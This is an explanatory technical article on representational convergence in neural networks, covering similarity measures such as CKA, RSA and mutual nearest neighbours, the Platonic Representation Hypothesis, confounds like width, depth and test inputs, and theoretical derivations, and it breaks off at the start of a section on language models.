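# Shared training data or shared objectives: what makes independently trained neural networks represent the world alike

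## Why separately trained networks might resemble one another

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to place the same inputs in similar relative positions. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple numerical units. Training starts from random connections between the units and adjusts them until the network does well on an objective, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The objective constrains the network's output but leaves open how it encodes an input internally, so two networks could in principle reach the same accuracy with quite different internal codes.

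In practice, separately trained networks often encode the world in similar ways. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects reports of similarity between networks that differ in their random starting point, width, architecture, training images or objective, and even between image networks and text networks. What this similarity means depends on its cause. If it arises because the networks trained on the same photographs, it mostly reflects those photographs. Another possibility is that any network that is good at enough things has to encode the world in roughly one way, in which case future networks should show the same similarity, whatever data they train on.

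### Comparing two networks

For a given input, each unit in a layer takes a numerical value called its activation. The activations in one layer form a vector, often with thousands of entries, and this vector is the network's representation of the input.

Two networks cannot reliably be compared unit by unit. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained one image-classifying architecture four times on the same photographs, from four random starts. They noted that reordering the units of a layer, together with their outgoing connections, gives an equivalent network, so there is no reason to expect unit 7 in one network to correspond to unit 7 in another. Even after they reordered the units for the best match, some had a near-perfect counterpart in the other network and others had none. When two layers differ in size, their units cannot all be paired one to one.

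Neuroscientists had already met this obstacle when they tried to match the units of a computational model to the channels of a brain recording, as *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes. The obstacle can be avoided by comparing relations between responses. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) characterises a representation, in a brain or in a model, by the matrix of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. Two such matrices are comparable even when the systems have nothing physical in common. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the analogy of two maps of one city, which may have different edges and orientations but still show the same route from one landmark to the next.

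So a researcher feeds the same n test inputs to both networks and records the representations. Let X be the matrix of the first network's representations, with one row per input and one column per unit, and Y the matrix of the second network's, each column shifted so that it averages zero. Double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of neural networks, is then

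CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The CKA formula compares the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the inner product of every pair of representations within each network. An inner product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treating each as a single long list of numbers. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating one network's space, reordering its units or multiplying all its activations by a constant does not change it.

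Kornblith and colleagues argue against using a similarity score that also stays the same when individual directions in a representation stretch or shrink, even though the next layer could undo the stretching. They prove that such a score is useless for wide layers, because it gives every network the same value when the representations have full rank and the layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs.

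Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works with distances. Write d(X) for the list of the n(n − 1)/2 distances between pairs of inputs in the first network, and d(Y) for the same list in the second. In the version that Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use,

RSA(X, Y) = corr(rank d(X), rank d(Y))

so that only the order of the distances counts. Two networks score 1 if they agree on which pair of inputs is closest, which comes next, and so on down the list.

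The mutual nearest-neighbour score keeps less still. For each input i, let Nₖ(i; X) be the set of its k nearest neighbours among the other test inputs in the first network. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

mNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i; X) ∩ Nₖ(i; Y)| / k

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) preferred this score to CKA because CKA counts agreement over all pairs, even very dissimilar ones. They remark that it may not matter exactly how dissimilar an orange is to Bill Gates.

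A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Network A has two units, one for the kind of thing and one for its size, and represents a dog as (2, 1), a wolf as (2, −1), a car as (−2, 1) and a bus as (−2, −1). Network B encodes the same two facts but gives size the larger weight, so the dog is (1, 2), the wolf (1, −2), the car (−1, 2) and the bus (−1, −2). The CKA numerator is 8² + 8² = 128 and the denominator is 16² + 4² = 272, so the score is 0.47. For RSA with straight-line distances, the dog–wolf and car–bus pairs are closest in A, the dog–car and wolf–bus pairs are closest in B, and the remaining two pairs are furthest apart in both. The rank correlation is 0.5. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is 0, because the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf in A and the car in B, and the nearest neighbours of the other three inputs also differ. If network C is A with its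 two units swapped and every activation doubled, A and C score 1 on all three measures.

A and B carry identical information, then, and their similarity is about a half or nothing at all, depending on the measure.

A score should also be compared with the level expected by chance. If two networks are unrelated, each of the n − 1 other inputs has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among a given input's k neighbours in the second network, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1), as Gröger and colleagues prove. With k = 10 and 1,024 test inputs, the setting that Huh and colleagues used for images and captions, chance agreement is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. CKA's chance level rises with the width of the layers, which is why careful studies also report a null baseline, the score after shuffling the inputs of one network.

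The test inputs also affect how similar two networks appear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained network and its input, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain the whole of a similarity score. Training the networks on separate data does not remove this influence, because they are still compared on the same or matching test inputs.

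### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation for the similarity in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (types of input, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". Reality here means the events in the world that generate the data, and a statistical model of it is a representation of the joint probability distribution over those events. Photographs and sentences record these events in different forms, and the hypothesis holds that networks trained on either recover the same underlying structure, even though they have no direct access to the events. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the objects outside only by their shadows on the wall. Huh and colleagues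 expect networks to converge more as they get larger and as their data and tasks become more diverse.

The claim has two parts, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. The first is that all networks that perform well represent things alike. Bansal and colleagues called this the "Anna Karenina scenario" in 2021, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The second is that the common representation reflects the world rather than some habit of photographers, web authors or engineers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) identifies a modest reading, on which different models approach a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, and objects to inferring from it a metaphysical view of one underlying reality. Asking what causes the resemblance requires only the modest reading.

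Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two networks cannot reach the same representation if their inputs carry different information. For example, it is hard to imagine a photograph that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also restrict their argument to systems optimised for many tasks, because a program that only predicts protein structures and one that only keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

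Later authors have mostly proposed narrower or different versions of the convergence claim. Gröger and colleagues limit it to local neighbourhoods, and Shang and colleagues look for convergence in the directions between inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) leaves open whether the global arrangement converges.

### Rival causes

The simplest explanation is that the networks trained on the same examples. Every dataset has quirks, and two networks that both learn those quirks will be alike in that respect. Shared data could also explain why stronger networks resemble one another more, since stronger models may simply be better at grasping the data's peculiarities (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

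Two networks trained on separate halves of the collection share no examples, but both halves come from the same source, so they have the same subjects in the same proportions and the same conventions of framing or phrasing. Any similarity between the networks could come entirely from this shared distribution. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) offers a partly similar explanation for language models, which may have in common the statistics of natural language rather than a model of reality.

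Data from separate sources can also be alike because the sources describe the same world. Photographers and writers work independently, but dogs appear near leashes in photographs and the word "dog" appears near "leash" in print because dogs and leashes go together in the world. This explanation, shared world structure, is the only one based on data that supports the Platonic hypothesis. The line between it and a common source is not sharp, since photographs and texts on the web come from overlapping groups of people with overlapping interests, and some of the agreement between them may reflect what people choose to record.

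The networks may also resemble one another because of what training required of them. Two classifiers with the same list of labels both have to separate the categories on that list, even if they trained on different pictures. This similarity comes from their common objective, the quantity that training minimises. A common objective is different from breadth of goals, which is the number and variety of tasks a network must do well. Predicting the next word is one objective, but Huh and colleagues count it as many tasks, since a good prediction may require grammar in one sentence and arithmetic in another. The same objective would involve a much narrower range of tasks if the network trained only on weather reports, and networks with different objectives can have equally broad goals. If breadth is what matters, the reason could be what Huh and colleagues call the multitask scaling hypothesis,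 that fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few.

Networks may also be alike because they share an architecture, whatever they have learned. Most current language models are transformers, which have their own fixed ways of routing information from layer to layer. Engineers do not choose architectures independently either. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers share preferences, including a wish for human-like systems, and are drawn to designs that suit the available hardware.

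The last candidate is a shared bias towards simple solutions. A large network could fit its training data in a vast number of ways, most of them needlessly complicated. Training favours the simple ones, partly because engineers explicitly penalise complexity, but it appears to do so even without those penalties. Huh and colleagues suppose that this bias grows stronger with size, which would push larger networks towards a smaller set of solutions. They also argue that if a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. Neither simplicity bias nor capacity is enough on its own to make networks similar. The simplest solutions to two unrelated problems need not look alike, so a simplicity bias can only amplify what the networks already share in their data or tasks.

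### What each design can separate

Several of these causes can act at once. To test one, researchers compare networks that differ in that respect and measure how similar they are. Any remaining similarity must come from something the networks still share.

| Design | What differs between the networks | What the design holds fixed, so that it can still explain similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Training examples; also the source, if the two sets have different origins | Objective, breadth of goals, architecture, simplicity bias, the world behind the data |
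| Different modality | Training examples, type of input, usually the objective | The world behind the data, simplicity bias; often broad goals and a related architecture |
| Different architecture | Architecture | Training examples, objective, breadth of goals, simplicity bias |
| Different tasks | The outputs to learn; also breadth, if one network has more tasks | Training inputs, architecture, simplicity bias |

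Real studies fit these rows imperfectly. Lenc and Vedaldi compared a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects, with one trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes. The data are separate, but both networks learned to classify photographs. Image networks and text networks can also have more in common than they seem to, because some image networks, such as CLIP, train on pictures together with their captions, so language enters through the objective. Comparing an image network with a text network also requires pictures with matching captions, which favours content that both pictures and text can express. Varying the tasks isolates the effect of breadth only if the number of tasks changes while their subject matter stays the same.

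Most of the networks available for study were built for other purposes and differ in several ways at once. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes that architecture and objective are correlated with the kind of data and tasks a model trains on. A gap between two families of models could therefore reflect any of these. Independently trained networks can also share training data, because two teams working separately can download the same web pages. Shang and colleagues list this overlap among the limitations of their comparison of 44 models. Researchers can gather many existing networks and try to isolate each factor, as *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) does for architecture, objective and training data. They can also train new networks that differ in a single chosen respect, but this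 requires a full training run for every network in the comparison.

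## How much similarity the measurement itself produces

Two networks that have learned nothing in common can still get a high similarity score. Part of the score comes from the arithmetic of the measure, and part from giving both networks the same test inputs. Gröger and colleagues show that greater width and greater depth can each raise the score. More capable networks are usually wider and deeper, which complicates tests of the Platonic prediction that similarity grows with capability.

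### Width and depth

The numerator of CKA adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. If the networks are unrelated, these covariances are zero on average, but with a limited number of test inputs each one comes out slightly above or below zero. Squaring makes them all positive, and wider layers contribute more of them. Let C be the matrix of covariances between two independent representations with d₁ and d₂ uncorrelated units of variance 1. Gröger and colleagues prove that over n test inputs

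E‖C‖² = d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

The denominator of CKA grows more slowly with layer width than the numerator, so the chance score rises, at first roughly in proportion to the ratio of units to test inputs. In simulations with unrelated random data, CKA approached 0.8 for the widest layers, while RSA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed below 0.1.

*From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact chance level of CKA when the test inputs of one network are shuffled. It is √(P₁P₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of test inputs and P is the participation ratio, a count of the directions along which a representation effectively varies. On 1,024 test inputs, two layers with participation ratios of 100 would score about 0.10 by chance, and two layers with participation ratios of 500 would score about 0.49.

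Width also inflates the score of networks that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of representations with a common signal and a true CKA such as 0.25. They prove that the measured score approaches 1 as the layers widen if the number of test inputs stays fixed.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* disputes that chance agreement fully explains why wide networks score higher, because the representations of trained networks are far from random. A wider layer can store different attributes in more nearly perpendicular directions, so the attributes interfere less with one another. Across 30 representations, the paper found less overlap between attribute directions in wider layers, but no such fall in the overlap between the raw representations. If so, wider networks score higher partly because they genuinely agree more. Both explanations can be true, since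 less interference should improve agreement on correctly matched inputs, whereas chance agreement remains even when the inputs are mismatched.

Depth also inflates scores. Researchers rarely know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 24-layer networks allow 576 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 576. Gröger and colleagues simulated networks with 2 to 128 layers of independent random numbers. The best CKA score rose with the number of layers even though no two layers were related.

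### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

They correct for this by measuring the chance score directly and rescaling the observed score against it. They leave the first network's representations unchanged and shuffle the rows of the second's, so that the representation of a dog photograph may be paired with that of a caption about a bridge. This removes the correspondence between inputs but preserves each network's width, depth and internal geometry. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, then repeat the whole search over layers and record the highest score.

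After several hundred shuffles, the observed score and the shuffled scores go into one ordered list. The threshold τ is the value 95 per cent of the way up, which with 500 shuffles is the 476th lowest of 501 scores. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

calibrated score = max[(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

For example, an observed score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20 after calibration. Calibrating the highest score as a whole is important because the result still rose with depth when Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum.

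They applied the method to the image–text comparison that Huh and colleagues had used as evidence for convergence. The comparison used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | What it compares | Before calibration | After calibration |
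|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Inner products of all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, with a formula that corrects for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Fit after rotating one representation onto the other (vision models from one family only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | Identity of the 10 closest inputs | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | Identity of the 100 closest inputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |

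The global measures lost much of their trend, while the neighbour measures kept theirs. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. Image and text networks therefore share some global structure, but there is much less evidence that this shared structure increases with capability. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not negligible.

Gröger and colleagues then tested whether networks also place neighbours at similar distances. They used a version of CKA that depends only on the exact distances between very close inputs. The raw scores were near 1, but calibration reduced them to about zero. The networks placed the same inputs close together, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

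They concluded that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's account of relations in the *Categories*. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because a match in the whole geometry implies matching neighbourhoods, but not the reverse.

### Is the surviving similarity only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper tests a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the test inputs with the least total length. Across the same 204 pairs and with the same calibration, the proportion of links two networks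 shared generally rose with model size. When the lengths of the shared links also had to agree fairly closely, the tree score fell to 5.5 per cent of its original value and the neighbour score to 5.8 per cent. On this evidence, whether a measure compares relations or distances matters more than whether it is local or global.

The spanning tree may be less global than it appears, though. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and finds that these links make up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models share. The remaining links agreed more than expected by chance in nearly all model pairs, but no trend with model size was established.

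The same paper also challenges the calibration. It reports that the pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold for the highest score, even if another pair matches better. Calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families tested. The LLaMA-1 figures come from only three model sizes and are weak evidence on their own, but the result is enough to leave global convergence an open question.

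The two groups also report different results for unbiased CKA. Its trend vanished when Gröger and colleagues calibrated it, but changed by at most 0.06 in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Gröger and colleagues pooled language models from different families, while *From Plato to Aristotle* compared models of different sizes within one family, which may explain some of the difference.

Even the neighbour trend can depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each representation to the same length. For the BLOOMZ language models at middle depth, omitting the clipping reversed the trend with model size, from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. The evidence that neighbour agreement exceeds chance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it grows with scale.

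### Structure in the test inputs

Calibrating against shuffled data does not correct for similarity that both networks inherit from the test inputs. If two photographs have similar pixels, even networks with random connections may give them similar representations. Shuffling breaks the pairing between the two networks' representations of each photograph, so this similarity is missing from the shuffled baseline and the calibration counts it as real agreement between the networks.

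In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the problem using ResNets, a common type of image classifier. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every connection of a trained one. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a copy of it trained further on similar images scored only 0.95.

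Their correction measures how similar the test images' pixels are, then uses regression to subtract the part of each network's similarity matrix that pixel similarity predicts. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The correction helped mainly in the early layers. In the second half of the network, neither the original nor the corrected CKA could reliably distinguish related trained networks from random ones.

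An informal extension of Huh and colleagues' experiment compared ImageNet-trained image models on ImageNet-O, a collection designed to fall outside ImageNet's distribution. The models still aligned on ImageNet-O, but not on randomly generated images. Agreement evidently does not require test images like those in training. Because the experiment changed only the test images, it cannot show that networks would agree without common training data. The lack of alignment on random images is also hard to interpret, since these images contain no objects to recognise and are all about equally far from one another.

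*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* tries to separate the contribution of the test input from that of the network. It models the representation of an input X as

representation of X = A(Z(X) ⊙ M) + η

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes the input has, such as being a dog or being outdoors. It is the only term that is the same for every network. M lists the weight the network gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A assigns each attribute a direction in the network's space, and η is error from limited training data.

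The paper tests each component. To recover the attributes, it uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a representation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Two models usually shared more neighbours when compared on these features than on the original representations, particularly if one handled images and the other text. Subtracting each model's average representation, to reduce differences between models, made every pair more alike.

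To study error, researchers sorted common English words by frequency and compared models on groups of 500. Language models and text-embedding models agreed less on rarer words, and agreement fell roughly in line with one over the square root of frequency, as ordinary sampling error would predict. The trend held when the researchers used only words that all the models read as a single unit, or only words of one grammatical type.

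The frequency result affects any comparison of networks with separate training data, because they will look more alike on a test set full of things common in both training sets. The attribute model does not show that the test inputs alone produce agreement on Z(X). Any network can pass on the pixel similarity between inputs, but it has to learn to detect dogs. The Platonic hypothesis is meant to explain why separate networks learn to detect the same attributes.

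### Untrained networks and ceilings

Untrained networks help to measure the similarity that shuffling doesn't remove. They have the same architecture as their trained counterparts and receive the same test inputs, but they have learned nothing, so any similarity between two of them must come from the architecture, the inputs or chance.

In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) found that pairs of network families with more neighbours in common before training also tended to have more in common afterwards. The correlation was 0.69 across 21 pairs of vision families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of text families. Families with similar architectures may also be trained similarly, so the correlation does not prove that the initial agreement survives training.

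Studies differ on how large the untrained baseline is. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), a study of encoders trained without human labels, reports 30 to 100 times more alignment between trained networks than between untrained versions of the same networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* found that untrained networks scored near the floor, but it compared them with trained networks, so the result doesn't show how similar untrained networks are to each other.

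*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports the opposite result for one pair of language models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. In their middle layers, CKA was higher between the untrained versions than between the trained ones. The paper attributes this to a few very large activations that dominate CKA in trained networks. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would give a negative similarity, which makes little sense as an estimate of what training contributed.

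Raw scores can understate similarity for a related reason. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that structure irrelevant to the task can dominate both RSA and CKA, making two networks that compute the same function appear arbitrarily different. A low score therefore does not prove that two networks solved the task differently.

Scores between networks of the same kind provide a ceiling for interpreting high scores. These networks do not usually score 1 against each other, because their random starts differ, so 1 is an unfair standard for networks of different kinds. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* breaks each of 162 models into dimensions, such as one on which animals score highly, and measures how consistently each dimension recurs in the other models. After correction for chance, the most widely shared dimension scored 0.54. Independent runs of the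 same model gave a median of 0.84, so 0.54 is 64 per cent of the ceiling.

Which ceiling to use depends on the question. *To Align or Not To Align* proves that if two objectives favour different neighbours for the same input, models trained on them can agree only up to a limit, no matter how much they are trained. Dividing the measured similarity by this limit is useful for judging whether two models can be combined, but in a study of what causes similarity it would hide the effect of the objective.

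The ceiling must also come from the same test set as the score. *From Plato to Aristotle* increased the number of test images from 256 to 16,384 while keeping k at 10. The typical neighbour score of an image–text pair fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the score for language models that differed only in their random start barely changed. Each input has closer neighbours in a larger test set, which makes the test finer, so Koepke and colleagues regard the surviving local agreement as coarse. But the chance level fell faster than the image–text score, from 0.039 to 0.0006. The image–text score therefore rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance, so the same data can look like a collapse or an improvement depending on the baseline.

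### A worked subtraction

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose a researcher trains two image classifiers with different architectures on the same photographs, then trains both again on separate photographs. All scores are mutual nearest-neighbour scores with k = 10 on the same 1,024 test images.

| Comparison | Illustrative score |
|---|---|
| Different architectures, same training photographs | 0.46 |
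| Different architectures, separate training photographs | 0.40 |
| Untrained versions of the two networks | 0.12 |
| Separately trained networks, with the test images of one shuffled | 0.01 |
| Same architecture and training photographs, different random starts | 0.70 |

The raw score is 0.46. Using separate photographs reduces it to 0.40, so shared examples account for 0.06. Subtracting the untrained score of 0.12 leaves a residual similarity of 0.28. The shuffled score does not need to be subtracted as well, because the untrained score already includes chance agreement. The most the researcher could expect above the same baseline is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58, so the networks reach 0.28/0.58, or 48 per cent, of the available similarity.

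This calculation assumes that the agreement between the untrained networks persists after training. If training erased it, the researcher should subtract only the chance score of 0.01. The residual would then be 0.39 out of a possible 0.69, or 57 per cent. In either case, the residual could come from the networks' common objective, the breadth of their tasks or the world itself.

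## Theory: how a common world could align networks that share no data

In theory, two networks can learn the same representation without sharing any training examples. In the simplest model, this happens if their data record the same world with the same statistics and both networks train on the same suitable objective. Huh and colleagues derived this result for an idealised world, and later papers extended it to other objectives and to artificial languages. None of these derivations depends on how many tasks a network performs, so together they make the best theoretical case that shared world structure is enough to align networks.

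### From co-occurrence to geometry

The theory idealises the world as a sequence of discrete events that follow an unknown probability distribution. An observation function turns each event into a measurement, such as a pattern of pixels or a word. Each such function is deterministic and one-to-one, so each event has exactly one picture and one word, and no information is lost.

Some events tend to happen close together. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a pair of nearby moments contains events a and b, and let P(a) be the probability of a on its own. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two events is

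PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

It is zero if a and b occur together as often as they would if they were independent, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

The network in the derivation is a contrastive learner. It trains on positive pairs, which are observations that occurred close together, and negative pairs, which are observations picked independently, and it learns to tell the two kinds apart. It assigns each observation a vector f, and the inner product of two vectors is its estimate of the log odds that the pair is positive. If a share q of the training pairs is positive, Bayes' rule gives the correct log odds:

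log [q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b))] = PMI(a, b) + log [q / (1 − q)]

A learner with the lowest possible loss therefore satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

where c is the same for every pair. Another common contrastive loss trains the network to pick out one positive example from several negatives. Its offset could in principle depend on a. But swapping a and b changes neither the inner product nor the PMI, so this offset must be constant too.

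The second modality enters in the last step. Because observation is one-to-one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two words. The PMI of the pixels therefore equals the PMI of the words. An image network and a text network will have the same inner products up to a constant, and the constant cancels when the inner products are converted into distances:

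|f(a) − f(b)|² = f(a) · f(a) + f(b) · f(b) − 2 f(a) · f(b)

All the distances match, so the two representations can differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection.

### A world of three events

Suppose a world contains only dogs, leashes and cars. The table shows how often each ordered pair occurs among 100 pairs of nearby events.

| | Dog | Leash | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 2 | 4 |
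| Leash | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Car | 4 | 4 | 72 |

Dogs and leashes each make up 10 per cent of events, and cars make up 80 per cent. If events were independent, 1 pair in 100 would be a dog followed by a leash. The actual figure is 2 in 100, so the PMI of a dog and a leash is log₂(0.02/0.01) = 1. The PMI of a dog and a car is log₂(0.04/0.08) = −1. The PMI is 2 for two dogs or two leashes, and 0.17 for two cars.

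If training uses two positive pairs for every negative one, c is log₂ 2 = 1. The inner products must then be 3 for a dog with itself, 2 for a dog and a leash, 0 for a dog and a car, and 1.17 for a car with itself. The vectors (1.58, 0.71, 0) for dog, (1.58, −0.71, 0) for leash and (0, 0, 1.08) for car meet these requirements. A network trained only on photographs could learn them, and a network trained only on words could learn the same vectors with its units in a different order. In both networks, the dog is 1.41 from the leash and 2.04 from the car.

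Suitable vectors exist only if c is large enough, here at least about 0.2. Huh and colleagues prove that such a c exists if the world is sufficiently smooth. Their condition is stricter than necessary, since it excludes any two different events that occur together more often than chance predicts, as dogs and leashes do here. They expect it can be relaxed.

### Colour in pixels and in words

Huh and colleagues looked for the predicted match in real data on colour. For vision, they counted how often each pair of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and used the counts to calculate the pair's PMI. They treated colours with a high PMI as close together and found the three-dimensional arrangement that best fitted these distances.

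For language, they put each of 20 colour words into three short sentences, such as "The color of this thing is" followed by the word. They ran the sentences through two text networks, one contrastive and one that predicts missing words, and arranged the colours by the distances between the resulting vectors. After rotation and rescaling, the arrangements from pixels and from text both looked roughly like CIELAB, a colour space whose distances approximate the differences people perceive.

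The study supports the idea that pixels and words can contain the same relational structure. It is weaker evidence about trained networks, because the visual arrangement came directly from counts, without an image network. Huh and colleagues present the match as a picture, with no similarity score or null baseline. Colour may also be an unusually favourable case, since it has few dimensions and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

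### What the derivation assumes

The least realistic assumption is that observations are one-to-one. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. If a language had one word for both dogs and leashes, a text network would have to give them the same vector, while the image network kept them 1.41 apart. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information common to both inputs then limits how closely the networks can align. They found better alignment with more detailed captions.

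Observations in one modality also contain information that the other lacks, such as the viewpoint of a photograph or the wording of a caption. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that any part of a representation that encodes such details reduces its best possible match with the other network's representation, whatever that network learns.

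The co-occurrence statistics must also be the same in both modalities. Writers may not mention the leash when they describe a dog. If dogs and leashes appeared together half as often in text as in photographs, while each remained equally common overall, their PMI in text would be 0 instead of 1. Balestriero and LeCun give an upper bound on the resulting mismatch for one family of objectives. The bound increases with the difference between the two tables of co-occurrences, and it is tighter for structure that stands out from the rest. In 300 small simulated worlds, the mismatch never exceeded 18 per cent of the bound, so networks may tolerate differences in statistics better than the bound implies.

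The third assumption is that both networks have an objective from the same family. Balestriero and LeCun prove a similar result for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, called a positive pair, while another term in the loss stops all the vectors from becoming identical. If an image JEPA and a text JEPA use positive pairs that relate the same states of the world, and the objective has only one solution up to rotation, the two networks learn the same representation up to rotation. In the version with the fullest proof, the network minimises the squared distance between positive pairs, while its units must be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1.

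With two units, the solution for the three-event world under this objective is dog (2, 2.24), leash (2, −2.24) and car (−0.5, 0). The dog is now 4.47 from the leash and only 3.35 from the car, so its nearest neighbour is the car, whereas under the contrastive objective it was the leash. Image and text networks both trained this way would match each other perfectly, but their nearest neighbour for the dog would differ from the one in Huh and colleagues' derivation, even though the world and its statistics are the same. Shared world structure therefore determines the representation only in combination with an objective, and in both proofs the two networks have the same objective.

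Next-word prediction constrains the geometry even less. Balestriero and LeCun show that its ideal solutions can differ by any invertible linear map, so an input can have different nearest neighbours in two of them.

They also tested how much the choice of positive pairs matters. They trained an image network on 29,000 photographs and several text networks on the captions, five per photograph. They then compared the networks on 1,000 new photographs and captions, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10.

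| What the text network learned to do | Score against the image network |
|---|---|
| Give similar vectors to different captions of one photograph | 0.062 |
| Give similar vectors to altered copies of one caption | 0.047 |
| Predict the next word | 0.042 |
| Predict the next word, with two captions of one photograph in a row | 0.043 |
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.010 |

Information about which captions described the same photograph barely helped the next-word predictor, but it helped considerably when the objective used it directly. All the scores are low, however. The image network also learned from crops of single photographs, so the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions. The networks' data were less separate than they seem, since the captions described the photographs used to train the image network, and the best text network relied on information about which captions went together.

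### When training picks the solution

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, attribute the similarity to the training procedure. They study two deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. The networks learn to produce the same outputs from the same underlying data, but each receives a different invertible transformation of that data.

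Such a network can produce the same output in infinitely many ways. If two successive connections have strengths 2 and 3, replacing them with 1 and 6 leaves the product unchanged. With many units, these choices stretch the internal representation in different ways, so most of the best solutions don't match. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches, is slightly biased toward solutions where the loss changes less steeply. Ziyin and Chuang prove that this bias selects solutions in which every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale.

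Ziyin and Chuang conclude that, in this model, the similarity has nothing to do with multitasking. But the perfect match can easily break down. A penalty on large connection strengths destroys it, as do features that only one network's data contain. Transforming the outputs that one network has to learn also destroys it, even if the transformation is invertible. The proof therefore allows the inputs to differ much more than the objective. It also covers only linear networks, and Ziyin and Chuang leave realistic ones to future work.

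### Two languages with a common hidden structure

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that every observation is a one-to-one copy of an event. They also replace the contrastive objective with next-word prediction, the objective used to train most language models. They assume that sentences have a hidden hierarchy whose upper levels are the same in all languages, while the lower levels differ.

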